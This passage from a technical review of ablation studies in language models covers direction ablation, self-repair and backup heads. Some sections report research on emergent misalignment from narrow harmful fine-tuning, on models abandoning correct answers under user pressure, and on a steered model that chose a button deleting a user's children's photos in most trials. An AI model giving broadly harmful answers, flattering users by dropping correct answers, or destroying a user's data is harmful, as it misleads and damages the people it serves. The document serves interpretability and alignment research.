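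Setting the component to zero may also be too weak. Suppose the component is usually 4 when the model asks a question and −2 when it answers. Ablation sets both to zero, which is still above the answering value. Subtracting a fixed amount can lower the component further. When Jalal-Kamali subtracted 3 times the unit direction at layer 40 alone, the share of clarifying questions fell from 40% to 16%, about as low as after ablation at all 80 layers. Subtracting 12 times the unit direction eliminated them, and adding 12 times raised their share to 86%. These last two changes were about as large as the stream itself, whose median length at that layer was 12.1.

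The direction may represent the ambiguity of the request more than any decision to ask about it. A probe on the 70B model's activations predicted with 87% accuracy which requests would lead to a clarifying question, where chance is 50%. The same kind of probe reached 72% on a 1B model that had not written any of the responses, so some of what the probe detected must have come from the prompts. An ablation would also reduce clarifying questions if it made ambiguous requests look clear.

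### Giving up a correct answer

Chat models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models. They asked each model factual questions, objected in one of four ways (plain doubt, an appeal to authority, distress or other people's opinions), and recorded a flip if a correct answer became a wrong one. They computed the direction as the average difference in activations between flips and cases where the model kept its answer, comparing within each question so that differences in difficulty would not distort the result.

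Aamir and Bin Adil treated the direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a larger component along the direction than a randomly chosen case without a flip, so 0.5 is chance. The direction also had to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. All five models below 7 billion parameters failed, and the three larger ones passed.

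They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the eight models:

| Model | AUROC | Flips before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

After the direction was ablated, flips fell by about a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B and did not clearly change in the other two models. Aamir and Bin Adil concluded that ablation works where the direction passes by a wide margin. They predicted that it would have no effect in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had an AUROC of 0.720. They postponed that test because of a spending limit.

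Qwen2.5-1.5B served as the negative control. If ablating a direction that failed the test had reduced flips, the intervention might just be disturbing the model. But the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so ablation could have had as large an effect there as in Qwen2.5-7B. A control in a different model also can't show what ablating an irrelevant direction would do in Qwen2.5-7B, and Aamir and Bin Adil did not ablate a random direction there. The Llama result is firmer because its interval excludes a drop of that size. The evidence that AUROC predicts the effect of ablation is therefore one clear success and one clear failure, in different model families.

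### Five measurement hazards

An effect of 4.8 percentage points is small enough for measurement details to matter, and Aamir and Bin Adil describe five that could have changed their conclusions.

Numerical precision can affect the measured effect of removing a direction. Many researchers run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared two 16-bit formats with 32-bit numbers, 10% to 12% of responses received a different label. These changes may cancel out in an average, but comparing an ablated run in one format with a normal run in another could produce a difference as large as the effect of the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil used 32-bit numbers throughout.

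Counting withdrawn answers as flips can also mislead. A model under pressure can switch to a wrong answer, which is a flip, or decline to commit to any answer, which is a withdrawal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 37 questions produced a flip only under plain doubt, and 15 only under an emotional appeal. When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted withdrawn answers, emotional appeals appeared more disruptive than plain doubt, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the ablation of Qwen2.5-7B, withdrawn answers fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model was not replacing flips with withdrawals.

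When an objection did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider, models often replied to the objection's premise. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, they pointed out that they have no friends. A grader can mistake such a reply for a withdrawn answer. These replies made up 50% to 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

The software used for ablation can change a model's behaviour even when it ablates nothing. Researchers edit activations through hooks, pieces of code that run in the middle of the model's computation. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of its responses when run in software that supports hooks, compared with under 1% in the software used for ordinary runs. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they don't bias the comparison, but the null result for Llama comes from a model that was already behaving abnormally.

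The last hazard arises when searching individual attention heads for a signal. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to require each head's AUROC to be at least two standard deviations above its average with shuffled labels, but this rule works poorly when a few shuffles give extreme values. The best of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, below its threshold of 0.924. Yet in 95% of shuffles, the best score among all 784 heads was no higher than 0.821, so the head failed the planned rule despite passing a stricter and more appropriate test.

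### A pain direction with little to remove

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other controls. They took the mean difference between pain and the controls, then removed from it the main directions along which the control sentences vary. In one test, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B had to press either a button that deleted photos of the user's children or a button that did nothing. It chose deletion in 75% of trials when the pain direction was added to the residual stream, 13% when random directions were added and 0% when nothing was added.

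Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write along it. They then gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insults, manipulates or repeatedly rejects them. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before. Removing a subspace of several pain directions gave the same result.

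The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which began to respond to some hostile messages as if they were jokes. When a user told the model that it thinks and feels nothing, it replied, "That's a good one!" This happened in 26 of 100 conversations after the researchers ablated two versions of the pain direction together, and in none after they ablated directions for fear or negative emotion, or a random direction.

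Tagliabue and colleagues warn that the null result is hard to interpret, because the intact models showed no distress that ablation could remove. The models mostly agreed with the user or stated that AI has no feelings. The button test has the same limitation, since ablation can't reduce how often a model chooses deletion if the intact model never chooses it. The direction might also affect processing that doesn't show in the models' text. A more informative experiment would start with a behaviour that the intact model shows, for example by asking it to write as a character in pain, and measure whether ablation weakens that behaviour.

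Some of the other null results are even less informative because the ablation was incomplete. Subtracting a slightly different direction at each layer during the run reduced the tracked component by only about 40%. The researchers therefore had more trust in the weight-editing results, for which they confirmed that the component was zero at every layer.

A null result is more informative when the model clearly performs the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Depth and distance could be decoded from the stream, but removing this information from it barely affected the models' behaviour. Removing the same small number of random directions did far more damage. Attention heads decide where to attend by comparing two vectors computed from the stream, a query and a key. Removing the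 same information from only the queries and keys sharply reduced attention to the most recent unclosed bracket. The weak effect in the stream therefore doesn't show that the heads ignore this information.

### Misalignment learned from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. If so, removing that direction would be a general remedy.

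Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this proposal on a wider range of training data. They trained copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different datasets and extracted a mean-difference direction from each. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice gave similar directions (average cosine 0.77), but medical advice and insecure code gave almost orthogonal ones (cosine −0.04). The format of the data explains some of this difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code and trained a Qwen model on it, the cosine between the resulting direction and the one from the original advice was only 0.46.

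In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model instead raised them to 15.28%.

The increase may have occurred because ablation can raise a component as well as lower it. If the medical model's stream normally has a component of −3 along the insecure-code direction, setting it to zero moves the stream 3 units towards misalignment. Li and colleagues did not include a random direction in this comparison, so a general disturbance could also be responsible. Either way, the result is good evidence against using one misalignment direction for every model.

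*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a similar partial effect in Qwen2.5-32B. After the model was trained on openly harmful advice, ablating its own misalignment direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

### Removal during training

Researchers can also remove a direction while a model is learning, so that training can't use it. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a version of this called concept ablation fine-tuning, in which they projected chosen directions out of the activations during fine-tuning and then tested the model without the projection. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in one Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

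*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar experiment with a subspace of several directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researcher found the subspace before any harmful training by running the model on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Projecting the subspace out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

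The projection also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model may therefore have avoided broad misalignment because it learned little from the harmful examples, which would make the 0.0% less impressive. Removing the subspace from the weights after training did not work. In the most precise of three attempts, about 97% of the signal re-formed inside the cleared subspace.

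Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from its misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. They trained all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering their activations away from the direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate in either model. But misalignment fell when they constrained training on insecure code to be orthogonal to the direction.

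One proposed explanation for the difference is that the misalignment direction plays a different role in learning each task. With insecure code, the direction is a shortcut, and the model can still learn the task another way when it is removed. With openly harmful advice, the direction is one part of a solution spread over many directions, so removing it doesn't stop the model from learning the rest.

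That account explains why steering might fail, but less clearly why it would increase misalignment. Compensation could explain the increase. Suppose training favours a component of 5 along the direction and the researcher subtracts 3 at every step. The model can still reach 5 by learning to write 8, and the component is then 8 when the subtraction stops. Directional ablation shouldn't have this effect, because it sets the component to the same value whatever the layers write, so writing more doesn't help during training.

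### When one direction is enough

Whether one direction carries a behaviour does not seem to depend on model size or on how many components read the direction. Armstrong's ablation worked at every size from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads could reproduce the whole coupling between answers. In the two largest, the top ten reproduced only 28% and 40% of it, yet ablating the direction left just 10% in both. A behaviour can involve many heads and still depend on one direction if they all read the same signal.

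A more likely factor is how narrowly the researcher defines the behaviour. Armstrong's two conversations differ by one token, and the direction comes from the difference at that token. Clarifying questions and flips are broader categories. A model might ask for clarification because a request is vague or because its tone seems wrong, and it might abandon an answer because it was unsure or because the user was upset. If each reason has its own direction, removing the average of those directions will remove only part of each.

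Aamir and Bin Adil calculated a separate direction in Qwen2.5-7B for each of the four kinds of objection, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. Ablating one direction would therefore remove at most a quarter of a signal along another. The estimates are rough, since emotional appeals caused only 11 flips, but if they are even approximately right, ablating a single direction could not remove most of the behaviour.

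*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a direction might work in one context and fail in another. The direction may capture something that merely accompanies the concept in the original examples, or the model may encode the concept differently in each context. More varied examples can help with the first problem. In the second case, forcing all contexts to share one direction discards information, so the paper's method splits each concept's direction into a shared part and an orthogonal part specific to the context. Either problem could explain the near-zero cosine similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code.

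A concept can also affect behaviour partly through something outside its direction. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), replacing a model's residual stream with its state from another prompt changed the model's behaviour, and at least half of this effect survived the removal of the concept's direction. The directions of the study's 20 concepts had an average cosine of 0.50, but this overlap did not explain the part of the effect that disappeared, because removing only the component orthogonal to the other 19 directions reduced the effect by the same amount. The study could not identify what carried the part that survived.

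Such additional signals are hard to distinguish from the effects of a poor estimate of a single direction. Henry found that ablating one direction in Gemma-2-2B removed essentially no decodable information about the concept, and attributed this to the sample of 250 being too small for that model family. Fitting a new direction after the ablation and removing it too would not distinguish the two explanations, because whatever an inaccurate estimate leaves behind also lies along a new direction. Repeating the experiment with more examples could help, because behaviour that survives due to estimation error should shrink as the estimate improves, while behaviour that depends on other directions should remain. Jalal-Kamali fitted each direction to 50 requests, and Aamir and Bin Adil used 75 questions for Qwen2.5-7B, so both partial effects might grow with more data.

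## Why a behaviour can survive the removal of its cause

A behaviour can survive an ablation because researchers estimated its direction badly, or because other directions also carry it. It can also survive because the ablation changes the outputs of later parts of the network in ways that replace some of what was removed. Researchers call this self-repair. The term describes a pattern in measurements and doesn't imply that the network detects damage.

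### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablate an attention head and compare two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token when everything after the head is free to respond. ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. If nothing responded, the two would be equal. Suppose the head's direct effect is 0.5. Resample ablation brings this close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then

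self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and the rest of the network has made up 0.3 of the 0.5 logits.

If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda interpret this as breakage, in which later components relied on the head and perform worse without it. The formula gives only the net result, so a head whose removal causes 0.3 of repair and 0.3 of breakage would appear to cause neither. It is also of little use for heads that mainly pass information to other components, because their direct effects are small.

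### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B when they ablated whole layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. They expected an ablation to lower this logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. On most prompts and in most layers, the logit fell by less.

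Two changes in later layers accounted for the difference. When the researchers ablated the attention layer in block 18, for example, the attention layer in block 20 contributed more to the top prediction, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it by less after the ablation.

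The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they produced nearly all of it. At that layer, the direct effect of the ablated attention explained 92% of the variance in the response across prompts. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the two responses differ. Let an early component write x = u, where u comes from the input, and let a later component add f, so that the output is y = x + f. With u = 3, two versions of f make the output immune to the ablation of x:

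| Later component | Intact output | Output with x set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup: f = u only if x is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both versions x has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero. With erasure the signal never reaches the output, whereas with a backup it does, and another component supplies it once x is removed.

The researchers who first reported backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it could still encourage self-repair in other models. Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that models for tabular data recovered when researchers skipped a middle or late layer, but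 not when they skipped the first.

### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They ablated each head in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using a million tokens of Pythia's training data for the smaller models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect.

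On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it was close to zero, and for others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the effects of removing it. An average such as Chinchilla's 70% therefore can't serve as a correction factor for a single ablation.

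### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also found repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which no later attention or MLP layer reads. Only the final normalisation could be responsible. If S is its divisor in the normal run and S′ is its divisor after the ablation, then for a head with no other components after it

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A change of about 2% in the divisor has offset 38% of the head's direct effect. The final normalisation has amplified what the other components contributed, without replacing the information the head wrote.

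Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and so shrinks the divisor, because heads tend to write in directions that the stream already points along. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

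Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. Some percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that the researchers capped each one between 0% and 100% before averaging. The capped average would also be 30% if normalisation made up for all of the direct effect or more on three tokens in ten and none of it on the other seven.

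The estimate also depends on the definition of a direct effect. Rushing and Nanda hold the divisor fixed when they calculate the direct effect, so any change in the divisor counts as repair. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared this kind of calculation with direct effects measured by intervention in a GPT-2 model, and found an average error of about 49% across attention heads. The error disappeared in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. Some of what counts as self-repair when the divisor is held fixed is therefore part of the direct effect when the divisor is allowed to change.

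### Anti-erasure

Suppose a head adds x to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. With x = 2, the head's direct effect falls by 2 and the logit by 0.6, so self-repair is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4 logits. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Anti-erasure requires the neuron to respond to the head. If an earlier component drove both, the neuron would still subtract 1.4 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full 2.

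Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of four models. In each model, they ablated one head and measured how each neuron's direct effect changed. A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, this neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole raised it.

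Different neurons responded on different prompts. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head received the most repair, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. The few responsive neurons also account for only part of the layer's change. The researchers estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons hardly changed, and the other 40% changed by small amounts that partly cancelled. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron opposed the correct token on average.

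Rushing and Nanda identified these neurons by a negative direct effect that shrinks when the head is removed, whereas Kearney, and Gerstner and Schütze, found erasure neurons by comparing read and write vectors. A neuron could meet Rushing and Nanda's criterion by reading one direction that the head writes and opposing the correct token along another. Nobody has established how far the two groups overlap.

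### Suppression and backup in one task

The best-studied case of self-repair is the name-copying task on which Li and Janson tested optimal ablation. In this task, GPT-2 Small must predict "John" rather than "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate them, the model still usually gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

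*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) measured how much each later head's contribution changed when the name movers were ablated. Two copy-suppression heads supplied 39% of the repair. They had less to suppress without the name movers, which makes this a case of anti-erasure by attention heads. Most of the other heads that responded had no large negative effect in the normal run and began to support "John" only after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues concluded that these backup heads work by a different mechanism.

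Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts that add up exactly:

loss at the output = direct effect removed − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

After the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that most strongly retrieve the right name were ablated, later parts of the network restored 0.97 logits. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, leaving 0.14 for normalisation.

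The backup response in this sum is the net change across all other components. It can rise because heads begin to support the correct name, but also because an MLP neuron that normally opposes that name now opposes it less. The split shows that repair involves more than copy suppression and normalisation, but not how much of the rest is anti-erasure.

### Every ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a single explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A deletion experiment measures a later component only with the signal and without it. Those two measurements can't distinguish a component that switches on when the signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to the signal, so the researchers varied the signal in steps.

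In the paper, four instruction-tuned models judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, a core of one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they would have on the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model. The paper describes this as the share of the verdict that the core carries. That may be an overestimate, because swapping in the partner's value removes the signal for one answer and adds an equal signal for the other. If the margin responds linearly, removing the signal alone would reduce it by about half as much, or roughly 27%.

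To place any ablation on a common scale, the researchers define its dose. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, then m = (a + a′)/2 is the midpoint, Δ = a′ − a is the difference, and setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 if the activation is unchanged, 0 at the midpoint, where it favours neither answer, and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 4 on the current prompt and −2 on the partner. The midpoint m is then 1 and the difference Δ is −6, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3. This moves the activation past the midpoint and a third of the way from there to the value for the opposite answer. On the partner prompt, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of +1/3, so a third of the original signal remains.

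Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the activations are 1.2 and 0.8, the midpoint is 1 and the difference is −0.4. A dataset average of 0.5 then gives a dose of −2.5, well outside the range of the two natural activations. In the researchers' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor. A donor with the same answer gives a dose near 1 and hardly changes anything, while a donor with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1.

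### The straight-line law

The researchers then measured how later directions respond to the dose. A direction's contribution E is the amount by which the correct answer's margin falls when they replace the activation along that direction with its value on the partner prompt. A negative E means that the direction opposes the correct answer. They found that, for doses between −1 and 1, E roughly follows a straight line:

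E = own + γλ

The constant own is what the direction contributes at a dose of zero. The slope γ measures its coupling to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. For a neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, both own and γ are about −0.4 on true statements. Combining its line with the example activations of 4 and −2 gives:

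| Value of the core activation | Dose λ | Contribution E of the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | 1 | −0.80 |
| 1 (midpoint) | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1/3 | −0.27 |
| −2 (partner's value) | −1 | 0.00 |

The neuron works against the correct answer throughout, and this effect shrinks in proportion to the signal. Comparing only the first and third rows could wrongly suggest that the neuron compensates for the ablation, because its weaker effect raises the margin by 0.53 after the ablation.

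A counterweight does not have to oppose the answer in the intact model. With own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1, the contribution is zero at a dose of 1 and 0.1 at a dose of zero. This direction would look like a dormant backup that becomes active when the core is ablated, but its coupling to the core would be the same before and after the ablation. A standing coupling and a switch differ in how the contribution changes between these two doses.

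Of the 81 directions tested downstream of the cores, most of them single neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Some effects were large. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones after the core's signal was fully inverted. The original pretrained models showed the same kind of response, so instruction tuning did not create it.

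The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other directions. The researchers chose these 81 because they promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", which makes them more likely than most to affect a verdict.

Calling the relationship a "law" also overstates the evidence for a straight line. The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Their squared error, relative to measurement noise, was about four times that of straight segments joining neighbouring measurements, and about six times that of a quadratic curve. The response is smooth and close to a line, with a small but measurable bend. Past a dose of −1 it levels off and the line no longer fits.

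### One cause or several

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that it has one, and that deletion only releases a coupling already present in the intact model. On this view, much of the noise comes from the ablation method. Across the cores, the doses from resample ablation had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.6, on a scale where the intact activation and its opposite are 2 apart. A counterweight with a constant slope would therefore seem erratic to a researcher who did not track the dose.

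The researchers also tested the law on the name-copying task, where they had not chosen the components themselves. They varied the signal in two name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured the ten previously identified heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Earlier researchers had labelled five of the seven as backups. This is the best evidence that backup and suppression might be two forms of the same response.

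Two of the other three heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The third, another copy-suppression head, followed a curve because it responded to the name movers largely through the first copy-suppression head. When the researchers controlled that head as well, the curve became a straight line. This supports their account, but it shows that a component's apparent slope depends on which other components are controlled.

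The two papers' figures for the effect of normalisation are compatible because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of a head's direct effect to it, while the later study found that it could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a neuron that contributes −1 now contributes −1.02, a negligible change next to a response of 1 or more. But the same shrinkage raises a logit of 10 by 0.2, which is large next to a head's direct effect of 0.5.

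The interventions also differ, because deleting a head usually shortens the stream, whereas swapping in the opposite signal can lengthen it. The 4.5% limit comes from one neuron in each of three models, and the researchers state that it doesn't apply to deletion. Normalisation therefore remains a separate cause of repair in ordinary ablation experiments, although Gupta and colleagues' figure of 0.14 out of 0.97 logits suggests that its effect in GPT-2 XL is modest.

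Gupta and colleagues also found a difference between suppression and backup that a single law doesn't explain. When they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, the copy-suppression heads responded but the backup heads hardly did. The backup heads had responded when the researchers ablated the retrieval heads completely, so they seem to react to changes that reach them through other components. Their response to the original signal could still be linear, even though it is indirect.

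The dose account is convincing for the directions tested, and it shows that a response after deletion is not evidence of a previously inactive mechanism. It does not establish a single cause for self-repair in general. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 Small, the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons respond on different prompts, and slopes measured on one task can't predict which neurons will respond on another. Some directions might also have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only under ablation. The researchers who tested the dose account acknowledge this possibility, and their results don't rule it out.

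### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A head that contributes nothing until others fail will look irrelevant in any test of the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, address this by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of main heads. The score is the growth in its effect:

score = size of effect with the main heads removed − size of effect with them present

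The size is the average squared change in the logits, weighted towards tokens to which the model assigns high probability. If a backup head adds nothing while the main heads work and adds 2 logits once they are removed, its score is roughly 4 − 0 = 4, ignoring the weights. A head that always adds 1 scores 1 − 1 = 0, even if it is useful.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. Removing them reduced the average margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the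 method was not just finding heads that respond to any disturbance.

The top-ranked heads do support the behaviour. After the name movers were removed, fixing the top eight at their normal outputs stopped them from responding and weakened the behaviour by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Holding the final divisor and the other normalisation divisors fixed improved the ranking from 94.1% to 98.3%, and the known backups kept about 80% of their growth. Normalisation therefore can't explain most of the backup response in this task.

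The method misses anti-erasure. The neuron in the earlier example cancels 1.4 logits while the head is present and none once the head is gone, so its score is about 0 − 1.96 = −1.96. The method would rank this neuron near the bottom, even though the loss of its cancellation contributes to the repair. A researcher looking for erasure neurons would have to examine the most negative scores as well as the most positive ones.

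The results are also much weaker outside the name-copying task. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their scores and by how much repair they provided, in 12 tests covering four kinds of head. The two rankings agreed more than chance in 11 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The researcher also has to know the main heads in advance, and a poor choice will expose the wrong backups or none.

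### Why training might produce self-repair

Ablations don't occur in normal use, so a mechanism that only repaired their damage would seem useless. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can do without it. Rushing and Nanda consider another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the final output and many layers each reduce the remaining error.

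A calculation shows how this would produce self-repair. Suppose the correct logit is 10 and each of three layers adds half of what is still missing. The layers add 5, 2.5 and 1.25, for a total of 8.75. If a researcher ablates the first layer, the second adds 5 and the third adds 2.5, for a total of 7.5. The ablated layer had a direct effect of 5, but the output falls by only 1.25, so the later layers make up 75% of the loss. They follow the same rule in both runs, with no special backup mechanism.

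The later layers in this example are also counterweights. The second layer adds 5 minus half of what is already in the stream, which is a straight line with a negative slope. The dose account describes how components respond, and iterative inference suggests why training might have made them respond that way. The two are compatible, though no one has tested them together.

Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for the hypothesis. When they added one GPT-2 Medium head's output to the stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added. The head seems to contribute less when the stream already contains its output. In the name-copying task, they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy the name. Both kinds of head therefore appear to respond to the same signal, which reaches the name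 movers first.

Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Some heads attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences, and in the researchers' experience these heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. Many tasks also depend on several components acting in a fixed order, so a later layer can't easily replace an early step. The hypothesis may therefore explain repair only for tasks that many layers can perform.

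Self-repair also varies with model size. In each of six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues ablated enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect. The margin rose by about 0.05 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and fell by about 0.38 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so ablation can remove much more suppression there.

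In the four smaller models, the margin also rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects this overshoot and that larger models need less correction. Suppression and overshoot tended to rise and fall together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that one causes the other.

The 12-billion-parameter model still has protective responses. Preventing a selected group of backup heads from responding increased the loss by about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. The helpful changes may be spread over more heads and partly cancelled by harmful ones, but the researchers have not tested this. Size is probably not the only factor. In a similar test, Pythia-6.9B recovered about a third of what it lost, whereas Chinchilla 7B, which is almost the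 same size, recovered about 70% when McGrath and colleagues ablated its middle layers on factual prompts.

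## From a lost behaviour to a claim about its cause

A failed ablation is hard to interpret because the network may have repaired the damage. A successful one looks simpler. Suppose a researcher ablates a direction that separates plural from singular subjects, and the model starts to write "The keys is on the table". The researcher concludes that the model represents grammatical number along that direction. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

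1. The ablation removed grammatical number and little else.
2. The rest of the network worked normally.
3. The loss was specific to behaviour that depends on grammatical number.
4. So the direction was necessary for that behaviour.
5. So the direction is how the network represents grammatical number.

### What the ablation removed

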